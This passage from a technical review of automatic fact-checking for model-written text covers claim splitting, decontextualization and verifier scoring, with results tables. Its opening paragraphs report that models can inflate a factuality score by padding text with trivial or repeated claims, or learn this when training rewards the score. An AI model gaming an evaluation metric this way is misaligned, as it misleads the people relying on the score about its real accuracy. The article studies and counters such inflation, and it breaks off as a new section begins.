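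A score that counts every claim equally is easy to inflate. *CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. F1@K doesn't prevent this, because trivial claims also count towards its recall.

Jiang and colleagues showed how well the trick works by training models to write biographies full of obvious or repeated statements. The FActScore of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 54% to 83% with obvious statements and to 78% with repetition. Even GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, reached 82% by stating the obvious. (Models can also learn such habits when their training rewards a high claim score.)

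Their remedy, called Core, selects claims after the splitting and before the checking. It starts from a list of statements that would be true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". Each claim c gets the weight

w(c) = −log P(c | trivial statements),

where P is a small model's estimate of how probable the claim is given those statements. With natural logarithms, a claim with a probability of 99% has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 5% has a weight of 3. Core then picks the set of claims with the greatest total weight, on the condition that no claim in the set implies another. It also requires a minimum share of the selected claims to follow from the sentences they came from.

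With Core, the padded Mistral biographies scored 36% and 22%, below the 50% for ordinary ones, and GPT-2's obvious statements scored under 1%. Core should also remove some of the disagreement between splits. In the last row of the table on the girder sentence, the longest claim implies the two shorter ones, so Core can keep only one of the three. It would keep the longest, which is the least probable and has the greatest weight, and the report's score would go from 71% back to 80%.

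The selection also changes the scores of honest texts. Scores for ordinary medical answers fell from 83% to 71%, so scores with and without Core aren't comparable. Kartáč and colleagues also cite research that found frequent omissions with both Core and VeriScore on medical text. A reviewer who wants to find every error should therefore be careful about using Core to decide what to check, even if it makes comparisons between models fairer.

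The splitter can also introduce repetition that wasn't in the original text. Song and colleagues found that SAFE had split one statement about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The first three add nothing to the fourth. Such repetition can make a text appear more or less accurate than it is. Mitra and colleagues point out that if a splitter repeats one false claim three times, a mostly correct text can appear mostly wrong.

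### Mistakes made while splitting

A splitter can also change what the text says, and the most worrying case is when it corrects an error. Mitra and colleagues describe a text that calls Sydney the capital of Australia, from which a splitter extracts the claim that Sydney is the capital of New South Wales. The verifier then approves a true claim, and the error in the text goes unnoticed. If the splitter for the £3 million report could see the bridge record, it might correct the figure to £2 million, so it is safer to show it only the report.

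Splitters rarely invent claims when they are given good prompts. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, the source text supported 99% of the claims from Claimify and VeriScore and 97% of those from SAFE, but only 89% of those from DnD, another splitter. The model that judged support disagreed with the researchers on 5 of 80 claims, so small differences between these figures mean little. Even at 99%, about one of every 100 verdicts would be on a claim that isn't in the report. Wanner and colleagues recommend comparing each claim with its original sentence and dropping claims the sentence doesn't support. Doing so raised the FActScore in 80 of 84 combinations of model and splitting method, which suggests that most of the invented claims had been counted as the writer's errors.

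This comparison can't show what the splitter left out. VeriScore had the highest share of supported claims in Metropolitansky and Larson's test, yet its claims covered only 56% of the checkable pieces of information in the text, against 88% for Claimify. *DecMetrics* (Huang, 2025) therefore scores a split on three measures: whether the claims together imply the original text, what share of them the original supports, and how little they overlap. To measure overlap, it groups claims that imply one another and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ P(C) log P(C), where P(C) is the share of claims in group C. The entropy is log 4 for four distinct claims and 0 for four paraphrases of one claim. A splitter that returns the original sentence unchanged also gets 0, though it does well on the other two measures.

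The most recent audit is more encouraging. Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 segments of veterinary answers, most of them about a sentence long, which Gemini 3 Flash had split. They found problems in 11:

| Problem | Segments |
|---|---|
| The meaning changed slightly | 5 |
| The splitting was incomplete | 3 |
| A word such as "it" still depended on other text | 2 |
| A claim was uninformative | 1 |

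They found no invented or missing information. When they corrected the 11 splits by hand and reran the checks, the scores of those segments, which range from 0 to 1, changed by 0.07 on average. Over all 120 segments, the average change was 0.006.

An error of that size is negligible when comparing models. But at the same rate, a 30-sentence report would contain two or three faulty splits, and one of them could involve the most important claim. The sample is also small, so finding no omissions in 120 segments is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. A reviewer who must not miss anything can check whether the claims from each sentence together imply that sentence, and verify the whole sentence when they don't.

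## Making a claim mean the same outside its text

Splitting a text faithfully can still produce claims that nobody can check out of context, such as "It was closed to lorries". These claims need decontextualization, which means rewriting them so that they stand alone. Replacing "it" with a name is easy, but deciding how much else to add is harder because each addition could also be false.

### What a claim loses

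A claim can lose context without looking incomplete. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence promising customers a full refund if they cancel within a week. If the splitter drops the condition, the claim becomes that every customer gets a full refund. Dropping a hedge also changes the meaning, as when an update that "could potentially fix the bug" becomes one that fixes it. If a sentence reports that critics called a film thrilling, a checker can verify that they said so, but without the critics only an opinion remains. A comparison needs to name both things compared, since nobody can check "more code examples" without knowing which book had fewer.

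A name may not be enough to identify somebody. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim, from a text about the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Even if "Ann Jansson" replaces "she", evidence about a namesake could make the claim look true.

Missing dates are easy to overlook. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "The unemployment rate decreased in California" seems complete, but whether it is true depends on the period. Their splitter, Claimify, checks for phrases with more than one possible meaning, and this sentence has none. Rejecting every undated sentence would solve the problem, but they decided that it would discard too much text.

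The bridge claim lacks both a name and a date. Here are three ways to rewrite it:

| Version | Effect on the check |
|---|---|
| The bridge was closed to lorries. | A search may find a different bridge. |
| The Harlow bridge was closed to lorries in 2024. | The verifier knows what to look for. |
| The Harlow bridge, where an inspection in March 2024 found two cracks in the north girder, was closed to lorries. | If there were really three cracks, the whole claim is wrong, although the closure happened. |

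The last version loses the main benefit of small units, because a "wrong" verdict no longer identifies one fact. Even the second version involves some inference, since the year comes from the neighbouring sentences. A less careful rewriter might infer too much and write that the bridge closed "after the inspection in March". That claim is false, but the report only implied it. Flagging it would be useful, but a reviewer looking for the false statement in the report would not find it.

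### Clear, with as little added as possible

Gunjal and Durrett call a rewritten claim a molecular fact if it meets two requirements. The first, decontextuality, is that the claim must mean the same on its own as it did in the text, so that it identifies the right people, events and conditions. The second, minimality, is that the rewrite should add as little information as possible.

They define minimality by how many documents support a rewrite. If M is the set of rewrites that are clear enough, and E(m) is the set of documents that fully support the rewrite m, the best choice is the m in M with the largest E(m). "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is therefore better than a version that adds her birth date and club, because fewer documents mention those details. The definition can't be applied directly, since nobody can count all the documents that support each version.

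Gunjal and Durrett measured how often rewriting adds too much, using 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and two rewriting prompts, a simple one and the more restrictive one from SAFE. For example, a rewrite of "The album was released in 2018" named the album but also called it a compilation, which is a separate fact. To test such cases, they had a model write an article that supported the other facts in the answer but not the extra one. If the verifier accepted the original claim and rejected the rewrite, the addition had caused the rejection.

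This happened to 3.9% of all claims with SAFE's prompt and 13.4% with the simple one. Many of the additions were necessary. Changing "All taxes must be paid by April 15" to "In the US, all taxes must be paid by April 15" makes the claim harder to support, but the claim is unclear without the country. After reading the cases, the researchers judged that 1.7% of claims with SAFE's prompt and 9.6% with the simple one contained an unnecessary addition. In a biography with 35 claims, that would be about 0.6 and 3.4 claims. These claims are only at risk of becoming false alarms, because the evidence will often support the extra fact too.

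A second experiment tested the opposite mistake, adding too little. It used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name, such as the swimmer and the footballer called Dick Hanley. The verifier compared each claim with the Wikipedia pages of all the namesakes. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on the right person's page. The researchers' own method first prompts GPT-4 to identify whether several people share the name and what detail would distinguish them, such as a profession or birth year, then adds that detail to the claim.

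| Rewriting method | Average words | Correct, all claims | Correct, supported claims | Correct, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| SAFE's prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Every kind of rewriting helped, but it is less clear which is best. The simple prompt had the best overall accuracy, and molecular facts did best on unsupported claims. The percentages imply that only about 116 claims were unsupported, so molecular facts led the simple prompt by only about six claims. A reading of 25 claims per method supports molecular facts more strongly. The researchers found 13 of the molecular facts both clear and minimal, compared with 6 of SAFE's rewrites and 4 of the simple prompt's. Most of SAFE's rewrites were still ambiguous, and the simple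 prompt usually added too much.

Metropolitansky and Larson object that this method makes the model resolve the ambiguity from its own memory instead of the text, which can introduce errors. The method also assumes that only one name in each claim is ambiguous. *FaithLens* (2025) uses a more cautious prompt, which tells the model to check first whether a claim needs any change and, if the claim can't stand alone, to revise it as little as possible.

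### Judging the short claim beside the long one

*DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) keeps both versions of the claim. Its verifier receives the source document, the short claim and the contextualized claim, and is told to judge only the short one. In one example, from a text about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, the short claim is that "he" began his wrestling career. The rewriter added a legal name that, according to the researchers, belongs to another wrestler. The rewritten claim failed when judged alone, but DnDScore accepted the short claim, which was true.

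A verifier can also accept a rewrite that adds a false detail. Another of their rewrites describes Prince Daniel of Sweden as a sibling of Prince Carl Philip, but he is married to Carl Philip's sister. The verifier rejected the short claim that Prince Daniel belongs to the royal family but accepted the rewritten one. Wanner and colleagues present this as a case where context helped. The added context did lead to the right verdict on his membership, but the verifier also approved the false claim that he and Carl Philip are siblings.

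They also tested whether to split or rewrite first, using biographies by 12 language models. The scores below are average shares of supported claims:

| Procedure | Claims per biography | Each claim judged alone | Verifier also sees context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then rewrite | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Rewrite, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both in one step | 36.0 | 47.7% | 51.6% |

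Rewriting first raised the score by 15 points when the verifier had the context as well as the claim, but the order hardly mattered when it had only the claim. The table compares these scores with one another and not with correct labels, so it doesn't show which procedure is most accurate.

The 61.5% may be inflated. If the rewriter adds "the American filmmaker" to several sentences, the splitter can turn that phrase into a new claim each time, and the writer gets credit for the same fact repeatedly. Filtering out repeated claims with Core lowered the score only to 59.2%, though some repeats survived the filter. A larger problem may be the prompt's instruction to answer based on the reference document "and context". The context comes from the text under review, so a verifier that follows the instruction literally can use a claim to support itself. The instructions in *MedSNIP* forbid this.

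Splitting first is safer for scoring because it fixes the number of claims before anything is added. The single-step method needs only one model call and returns the same pairs of short and long claims.

### Would the missing context change the verdict?

People often disagree about whether a claim has enough context. Metropolitansky and Larson instead test whether the missing context could change the verdict. In their example, John Smith, a guest on a podcast about electric vehicles, supports government regulation. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search may find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the verifier would then mark the claim false. A claim about "the court" that halted the Florida recount can leave the court unnamed because only one court fits.

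The test has three steps:

1. A model writes a version of the claim with as much context as possible, or reports that nothing is missing.
2. A search system looks for evidence separately for the original and the expanded claim.
3. A verifier judges both, and checks whether evidence that supports the original also supports the expanded version.

A claim fails if adding the missing context changes the verdict. It also fails if both the short claim and the expanded claim pass, but the evidence for the short claim doesn't support the expanded one. For example, "Miller has been described as an architect" might pass because of a page about a building architect, when the text called Stephen Miller the architect of an immigration policy. The one exception is that if the expanded claim fails on its own evidence but passes on the evidence found for the short claim, the short claim counts as good because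 it led to a better search. This happened with 5.8% of Claimify's claims.

With Google as the search engine, 80.6% of Claimify's claims passed, against 78.2% to 78.4% for three other splitters. The context changed the verdict for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, and for another 7.9% the verdict rested on evidence that didn't fit the full claim. Some failures may be noise, since two searches for the same claim can also lead to different verdicts. The researchers did not report a comparison of repeated searches for the same claim.

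Claimify treats an ambiguity as resolved if a group of readers would probably agree on the meaning, given the question and surrounding text. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including the clear parts. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* similarly lets the splitter return "Cannot be decontextualized" instead of guessing. A reviewer should see a list of these unresolved sentences.

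When Claimify infers something, it can put the addition in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]", so the reviewer can see which words came from the text. Removing the stage that looks for ambiguity didn't measurably change Claimify's results on the context test, but the claims then covered the sentences' checkable content less well.

### Attaching context without merging it

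Liu, Thoma and Rettinger try to keep the context while still judging each part separately. Their system, TriQua, writes a simple fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For a more complex fact it adds qualifiers, each with a label and a value. The second version of the bridge claim would become:

(the Harlow bridge, was closed to, lorries), time: 2024

Words such as "not" and "may" stay inside the relation, so the triple can't become a stronger claim than the original. Conditions, times and places usually become qualifiers. For a reported statement, the source becomes the subject, so a claim about what critics wrote still names the critics.

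The verifier receives the whole structure and identifies the parts that are wrong. TriQuaScore is the number of supported parts divided by the total number of parts, counting each distinct triple and qualifier once. If the report gave the wrong year for the closure, this fact would score 1 out of 2, whereas a system that judges whole claims would score it 0 out of 1.

Liu and colleagues compared the scores with human scores on 157 ChatGPT biographies from FActScore, using five models to run the checks. TriQua's scores were off by about 8 percentage points on average, against about 9 for VeriScore and 8.5 to 10 for RefChecker, which uses only triples. When the researchers scored TriQua's facts as whole claims, the error rose to between 9 and 10 points, so the gain seems to come from partial credit. But the test probably favours partial credit, because the human scores also count small facts.

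On a harder set of answers about subjects such as virology and business, a model judged 98.5% of TriQua's facts faithful to the text, against 97.0% for VeriScore and 92.9% for RefChecker. More of VeriScore's claims were self-contained (98.0%, against 95.4% for TriQua), but VeriScore sometimes added context that wasn't in the source.

Checking every part separately can also make a verifier too strict. On short claims supplied with evidence, judging each claim whole gave an F1 of 87.6% with one Qwen model, while TriQua reached 83.5%. With a larger Qwen model, the gap was only 0.3 points. Of 50 examined claims that TriQua had rejected but both the label and the unsplit check had accepted, 23 had a flaw in the original claim or its label, often an exaggeration that the unsplit check had missed. In another 20, TriQua had rejected a reasonable paraphrase or inference.

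### Leaving the claim as it is

The other option is to give the verifier the original claim together with the full document. This removes the risk of a rewriter adding a false detail, and the verifier can look up a name or condition from several pages earlier. Systems that read only a few neighbouring sentences can miss such context. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a list item, "Investing in renewable energy sources", that could be advice or a report of what a company did. The introduction to the list may make clear which is meant, but fall outside the sentences the system reads.

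However, a verifier that reads the whole document for every claim needs 300,000 tokens of input for the report alone when a 3,000-token report contains 100 claims. Doubling the report's length doubles the number of claims and the context for each one, so the input quadruples. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a cost of $1.16 per claim for a verifier that reads the whole report, though much of that probably pays for searching and reading sources. Judging ten related claims together cut the cost to $0.21 but lowered accuracy from 83% to 76%.

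Some compromises take less work. VeriScore restores context while it splits the text into claims, which saves a separate rewriting step, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes. *EAVer* (2026) copies claims verbatim and groups them by the person or thing they concern, so that one search can serve several claims. Even when *ElementCheck* judges parts of a sentence, it uses the whole sentence, with its pronouns replaced, as context. On 2,468 sentences that both systems covered, it was better than VeriScore at telling supported, refuted and undecided sentences apart, with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each verdict) of 57% against 52%. The two were practically level at judging only whether a sentence was supported. ElementCheck also needed fewer searches, about 21 per answer against 34. But the systems differ in more than how they handle context,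 so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context handling.

A verifier that sees the full document may also treat it as evidence, or reject a true claim because something next to it is false. Nor does this method record how the verifier interpreted "it" in the claim. With a rewritten claim, a reviewer can see that the verifier checked the wrong bridge.

A search query still has to name the bridge, so some rewriting is hard to avoid. But the rewritten claim can be used for the search alone. The verifier can then judge the original wording, using the surrounding text to interpret it and only the retrieved sources as evidence. If the rewriter adds a wrong detail, the search may fail, but the detail won't become part of the claim being judged.

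## Whether splitting text into claims makes checking more accurate

Splitting a text into claims and restoring their context takes work and can introduce errors, so a reviewer should expect better verdicts in return. The case for splitting assumes that a verifier judges a small claim more reliably than a long passage, that evidence for a small claim is easier to find, and that the verdicts on the claims combine into a correct verdict on the whole text. Nobody disputes that splitting also shows an editor where an error is, but it is less clear that it makes the verdicts more accurate.

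### Judging small claims and finding evidence for them

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the usual reason to expect splitting to improve accuracy, that surrounding correct text can hide an isolated error. The system it describes extracts claims verbatim, so that the splitter can't correct a mistake in the process, and compares each one with the source.

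Hu, Long and Wang (2024), in *Decomposition Dilemmas*, tested how much the length of a passage matters. They took sentences from Bing Chat answers that people had already labelled and combined them into 3,000 passages of one to nine sentences. A passage counted as unsupported if any sentence in it was false. The researchers then had a verifier check each passage whole, and again after GPT-4o had split it into a fixed number of claims. These are some of the F1 scores:

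| Sentences in the passage | Checked whole | Split into 3 claims | Split into 6 | Split into 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

Long passages are harder to check whole, although part of the drop in F1 occurs because fewer long passages are free of errors, and F1 falls when supported passages are rare. Splitting passages into claims made verdicts more accurate for longer passages but less accurate for single sentences. At every passage length, splitting worked best with no more claims than sentences, whereas FActScore's splitter writes about four claims per sentence.

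The assumption about evidence has weaker support. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, checked 293 short claims with a nine-billion-parameter model. They first let it search small collections of passages that human annotators had used. A single search with the whole claim found the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system wrongly returned "not enough information" for 34 claims, even though the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. Almost any search would succeed in such small collections, so these results reveal little about searching the web, but they do show that many errors arise after the search.

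The researchers then switched to about twenty million Wikipedia passages and large archives of web pages, and accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Breaking each claim into questions and searching for each one did not make up the loss. This is surprising because some claims seem to need separate searches. In an example the researchers invented, checking that the founder of Acme was born in France may require one page that names the founder, another that gives her birthplace and a third that places the town in France. A search for the original claim could easily miss the third page. But most of the claims tested were single sentences, and finding evidence for a whole report with one query would be much harder.

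### How the verifier's mistakes add up

Many systems combine verdicts by a strict rule. For example, the system in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) flags an answer if any claim fails. Under this rule, a verifier that wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, with independent errors, would flag 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%, of error-free 50-claim documents. To reduce that to 10%, it could wrongly flag only about one in 500 correct claims.

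Such a flag is also very weak evidence that the document contains an error. Suppose another document has one wrong claim among its 50, and the verifier catches 80% of wrong claims. It will flag that document about 96% of the time, compared with 78% for the flawless one. The 78% figure will be lower if false alarms cluster in a few documents, but whether they do has to be measured.

Wrong claims that the verifier accepts also add up. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) estimates that 3.2% of the claims accepted by an automatic verifier were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), based on an expert's review of 100 of them. At that rate, a 50-claim document that passed every check would still contain 1.6 errors on average. A second model helped to find these errors, since 27% of the accepted claims it disputed were wrong, compared with 2%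 of claims chosen at random.

A more lenient rule reduces false alarms but misses more errors. In *HALLMARK* (2026), which tested checks for whether references in a bibliography exist, flagging a reference if any of three databases lacked it caught 84% of the bad references but also flagged 73% of the good ones. Requiring all three to lack it reduced these figures to 25% and 5%. These rules combine several searches for one reference, but combining verdicts on several claims involves the same choice.

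Averaging the claims' scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Hu and colleagues used the harmonic mean, which gives low scores a lot of influence, and accepted a text if the result was above 0.5. With 58 claims, one score below 0.017 fails the text even if all the others are perfect. GPT-4o-mini accepted 84% of the supported Bing Chat answers when it checked them whole, but only 17% after FActScore's prompt had split them into about 58 claims each. Splitting also raised the share of unsupported answers it caught from 26% to about 82%, but overall the model did no better than guessing on the split answers.

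With MiniCheck-7B, a small specialised verifier, the same split had the opposite effect, raising the share of supported answers it accepted from 23% to 87%. The reason may be that the procedure compared each claim with ten search results and kept the highest score. A single result often matches a small claim but rarely matches a long answer. In both cases, splitting mostly changed which kind of mistake the verifier made, and hardly changed how well it told good answers from bad.

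### Checking the same texts whole and split

*MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced this family of verifiers, reported an early test of splitting on ten datasets, most of which pair sentences with source documents. The researchers split each sentence into two to four claims and accepted it only if every claim passed. GPT-4's balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6%, while the cost of the test rose from $107 to $212. On some datasets, splitting quadrupled the cost. For seven smaller verifiers, the change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The researchers advised against splitting until it brought a clear benefit, but said it might still be needed to find evidence. Their test favored checking whole sentences, since the units were short and the evidence was already provided.

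Hu and colleagues included longer texts and had the verifiers use search results as evidence. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, so random guessing would score 50. AlignScore is the weakest of the three verifiers.

| Text | Verifier | Whole | Split with VeriScore's prompt | Split with FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.9 |
| | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 71.1 |
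| Political claims | AlignScore | 51.4 | 53.9 | 56.5 |
| | MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 | 59.3 | 56.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 58.4 | 59.4 | 58.1 |
| ChatGPT answers | AlignScore | 50.9 | 56.1 | 54.5 |
| | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 57.9 |
| Bing Chat answers | AlignScore | 50.2 | 51.8 | 53.0 |
| | MiniCheck-7B | 52.2 | 56.9 | 50.7 |
| | GPT-4o-mini | 54.6 | 54.2 | 49.6 |

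On every kind of text, FActScore's fine splits made AlignScore more accurate and the two better verifiers less accurate. VeriScore's coarser splits helped the better verifiers in four of seven cases, by one to five points. No arrangement got above 57% on the Bing Chat answers, which are the closest thing in this test to a long report. That is barely better than guessing, so the results on those answers can't settle which method is better.

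To see what had gone wrong, the researchers read cases where the verifier was right about the whole text and wrong after splitting. They found four kinds of splitting error:

- **Lost context:** from a sentence saying that other countries had proved an American regulator wrong about a drug, the splitter produced "Other countries have proved something."
- **Ambiguity:** "The bacterium was discovered in 1882" doesn't identify the bacterium.
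- **Over-splitting:** the list of claims from an answer about a fighter jet began with "I am an AI language model."
- **Changed meaning:** from a false statement that two Filipino figures had founded the World Bank, the splitter produced claims that they had not.

FActScore's prompt mostly caused over-splitting, and VeriScore's more often lost context. The researchers had a model look for these errors and revise the claims. With FActScore's prompt, this raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 58% to 67%, slightly above the 65% for whole answers. Some of that gain may come from splitting less, because the revision prompt also allowed the model to leave a text in one piece.

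Hu and colleagues summarise the trade-off in a formula. The change in accuracy from splitting is

A(small) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e),

where A is the verifier's accuracy on text of that size, e is the chance that a bad search spoils the verdict on the whole text, and E is the chance that bad splitting or searching spoils the combined verdict. Suppose that e is 5% and the verifier is right about 90% of small claims. If it is right about only 70% of whole texts, splitting pays off as long as E is below 26%. If it is right about 88% of whole texts, E has to be below 7%. The researchers did not measure e or E, so the formula explains the pattern without predicting when to split. It also has no separate term for the verifier's own mistakes adding up.

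### Matching the evidence to each claim

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, argue that results conflict partly because many verifiers get the same pile of evidence for every claim. They took 399 rumours posted on Twitter during five news events and split them into 1,169 claims. Annotators judged each claim and marked the few sentences in news articles that justified their verdict. The language model Qwen3-14B then decided whether each rumour was true or false, leaving out those whose truth was never established. In some runs it also received verdicts on the separate claims, either the annotators' or its own earlier ones. These are its F1 scores:

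| Input to the model | With the annotators' verdicts | With its own verdicts | Without verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole rumour and all its evidence | – | – | 0.56 |
| Claims, with all the evidence repeated for each | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Claims, each with its own evidence | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Splitting text into claims clearly improved accuracy only when each claim had its own evidence and the annotators' verdict. When the same evidence was repeated for every claim, the gain could be due to chance, even with those verdicts. When the model relied on its own verdicts, splitting made accuracy much worse if the evidence was repeated and slightly better if each claim had its own. But people had picked the claim-specific evidence by hand, which no reviewer of a long report could realistically do for every claim.

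The 0.63 is also evidence against the assumption that verdicts on the parts can be combined without loss, because the model misjudged many of the rumours even when given the annotators' verdict on every part. Some of these errors may be due to the labels, since those for whole rumours came from an older dataset, while the annotators judged the parts using only articles published within two days of the event.

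The researchers repeated the test without verdicts or matched evidence on two other datasets. Splitting lowered F1 from 0.76 to 0.69 on 1,181 claims from many subject areas and made no significant difference on 163 claims about COVID-19.

### Adjusting the split to the verifier

If the benefit of splitting depends on the verifier, a splitter could learn what claim size suits that verifier. To test this, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, merged single facts into claims of 2, 4, 8 and 16 facts and measured a verifier's confidence as the difference between the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, confidence peaked at one fact per claim for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, at two for an older Llama model and at four for a smaller model trained on FActScore data.

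They then trained a small network to decide, claim by claim, whether to split further, rewarding it after each split with the change in the verifier's confidence. On claims of two or four facts, the network's decisions raised confidence by an average of 0.07 compared with four fixed splitting prompts. For claims from PerplexityAI's answers, accuracy also rose by an average of 0.12, but by only about 0.07 over the best fixed prompt in each test.

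The results for ChatGPT's answers show the risk of using confidence as a reward. Lu and colleagues call the gains in accuracy there negligible, but the learned splitter produced lower accuracy than every fixed prompt in five of the six tests, despite producing the highest confidence in all six. The verifiers were also very weak. On the PerplexityAI claims, when the verifier had no retrieved evidence, accuracy with the learned splitter was between 0.35 and 0.46, below the 0.5 expected from tossing a coin.

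The splitter in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* learned from correct labels instead of confidence. The researchers first trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate splits written by a much larger model. They then rewarded it for correct formatting, claims that satisfied a quality checklist, and accurate verdicts from MiniCheck-7B. The accuracy reward was 1 − (p − l)², where l is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one, and p is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the verifier gave to the claims. For example, if a supported sentence yields three claims with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, p is 0.62 and the reward is 0.86.

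These are the averages over six test sets:

| Splitter | Claims per text | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 64.3% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.6% |
| Learned splitter by Lu and colleagues | 1.7 | 64.7% |
| Splitter trained with all three rewards | 8.1 | 71.4% |

The trained splitter did best, but the researchers did not compare it with leaving the texts unsplit. Hu and colleagues had tested the same verifier on whole answers from two of the same datasets, using a similar search, so a rough comparison is possible. On the ChatGPT answers, the trained splitter reached 56.4%, while whole answers reached 56.8%. On the Bing Chat answers, the splitter reached 55.5% and whole answers reached 52.2%. Training therefore seems to produce better splits, but these results don't show that a reviewer needs to split.

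The verifier's verdicts also make a poor reward on their own. When the researchers left out the checklist and the imitation stage, the splitter learned to write fewer, larger claims. The F1 score rose from 67% to 73% on data like the training set but fell from 69% to 65% on the ChatGPT answers.

### Splitting only complex sentences

*ElementCheck* decides for each sentence whether to split it, using a fixed rule that needs no training. After removing sentences with nothing to check and replacing pronouns, it works as follows:

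1. A model lists the entities in the sentence and links each pair that the sentence connects by a fact.
2. The system searches the web with the whole sentence and keeps ten results.
3. If all the entities are connected and no two are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the whole sentence.
4. Otherwise, the verifier judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. One refuted link makes the sentence refuted, and if the evidence supports every link, the sentence is supported.
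5. If no link is refuted but some remain undecided, the model writes new claims about those parts, searches again for each and judges them.

The last sentence of the bridge report would stay whole. June is linked to the bridge, the bridge to the repair, and the repair to £2 million, so the two entities furthest apart, June and the sum, are exactly three links apart.

The researchers tested ElementCheck with five different models and scored each system by multiplying its balanced accuracy by the share of sentences it gave a verdict on. On average across the datasets, ElementCheck beat VeriScore and another claim-based system, FastFact, with every model. With GPT-5.1, the strongest verifier in any of these tests of splitting, ElementCheck scored 57% and VeriScore 36%. Most of that gap arose because VeriScore gave a verdict on only 56% of the sentences. On the sentences each system judged, balanced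 accuracy was 65% for ElementCheck and 64% for VeriScore. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck needed about 26 model calls per answer, compared with 45 for VeriScore and 125 for SAFE.

The second search accounted for much of the accuracy. In a version that ignored the rule about links, adding the second search raised balanced accuracy from 55% to 70% and the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. Keeping twenty results from the first search instead of ten didn't help. This is evidence that specific queries find what broad ones miss, and it is better evidence than the study by Pavlíček and colleagues, although the second search also gave the verifier another chance to decide.

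The rule about links cut the share of sentences that needed a second search from 59% to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy. The saving seems to come from splitting fewer sentences, and which sentences are split may matter little. When the researchers fixed the share of sentences to split, choosing them by the rule scored 66.1%, while choosing by length, by number of entities or at random scored between 65.1% and 65.7%.

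### What this means for current verifiers

Differences in test conditions explain some of the conflict between these findings. Splitting tends to help when the text contains several sentences, the verifier is less accurate on long input, and each claim keeps its meaning and has its own evidence. When a capable verifier is given a short text and the right source, as GPT-4 was in the *MiniCheck* test, splitting adds computation and hardly changes accuracy.

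Most of the verifiers in these experiments are too weak or too old to show whether splitting helps the models of late 2026. AlignScore and the models used by Lu and colleagues often did no better than guessing, and Qwen3-14B and GPT-4o-mini are far behind current systems. A stronger verifier gains less from judging easier claims, but it should also raise fewer false alarms, so splitting could help or hurt overall. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) tested newer verifiers, including Claude Opus 4.6, on shorter answers and found that the benefit depended on what the verdict was meant to measure.

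Splitting has also become more reliable. When Bouchard and colleagues checked 410 claims by hand, they found one that misstated the original text and 13 that still depended on context, so many of the splitting errors that Hu and colleagues described may be rarer now. However, none of these studies had a current model check the same long reports as a whole, sentence by sentence, and claim by claim, with the same search budget each time.

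For now, a reviewer can judge each sentence in its context and split it only if it fails or contains several facts that need separate searches. Checking a failed claim again before rejecting the document is also worthwhile. If the second check clears 80% of false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 3% per claim falls to 0.6%, and the share of flawless 50-claim documents that fail drops from 78% to 26%.

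## Errors that lie between true claims

Joining true claims with "and" always gives a true statement, so a report made up entirely of true claims ought to be true as well. Yet every claim in the bridge report is true, and most readers would still come away believing that the inspection led to the closure. There are three ways a report can pass every check on its claims and still give readers a false belief:

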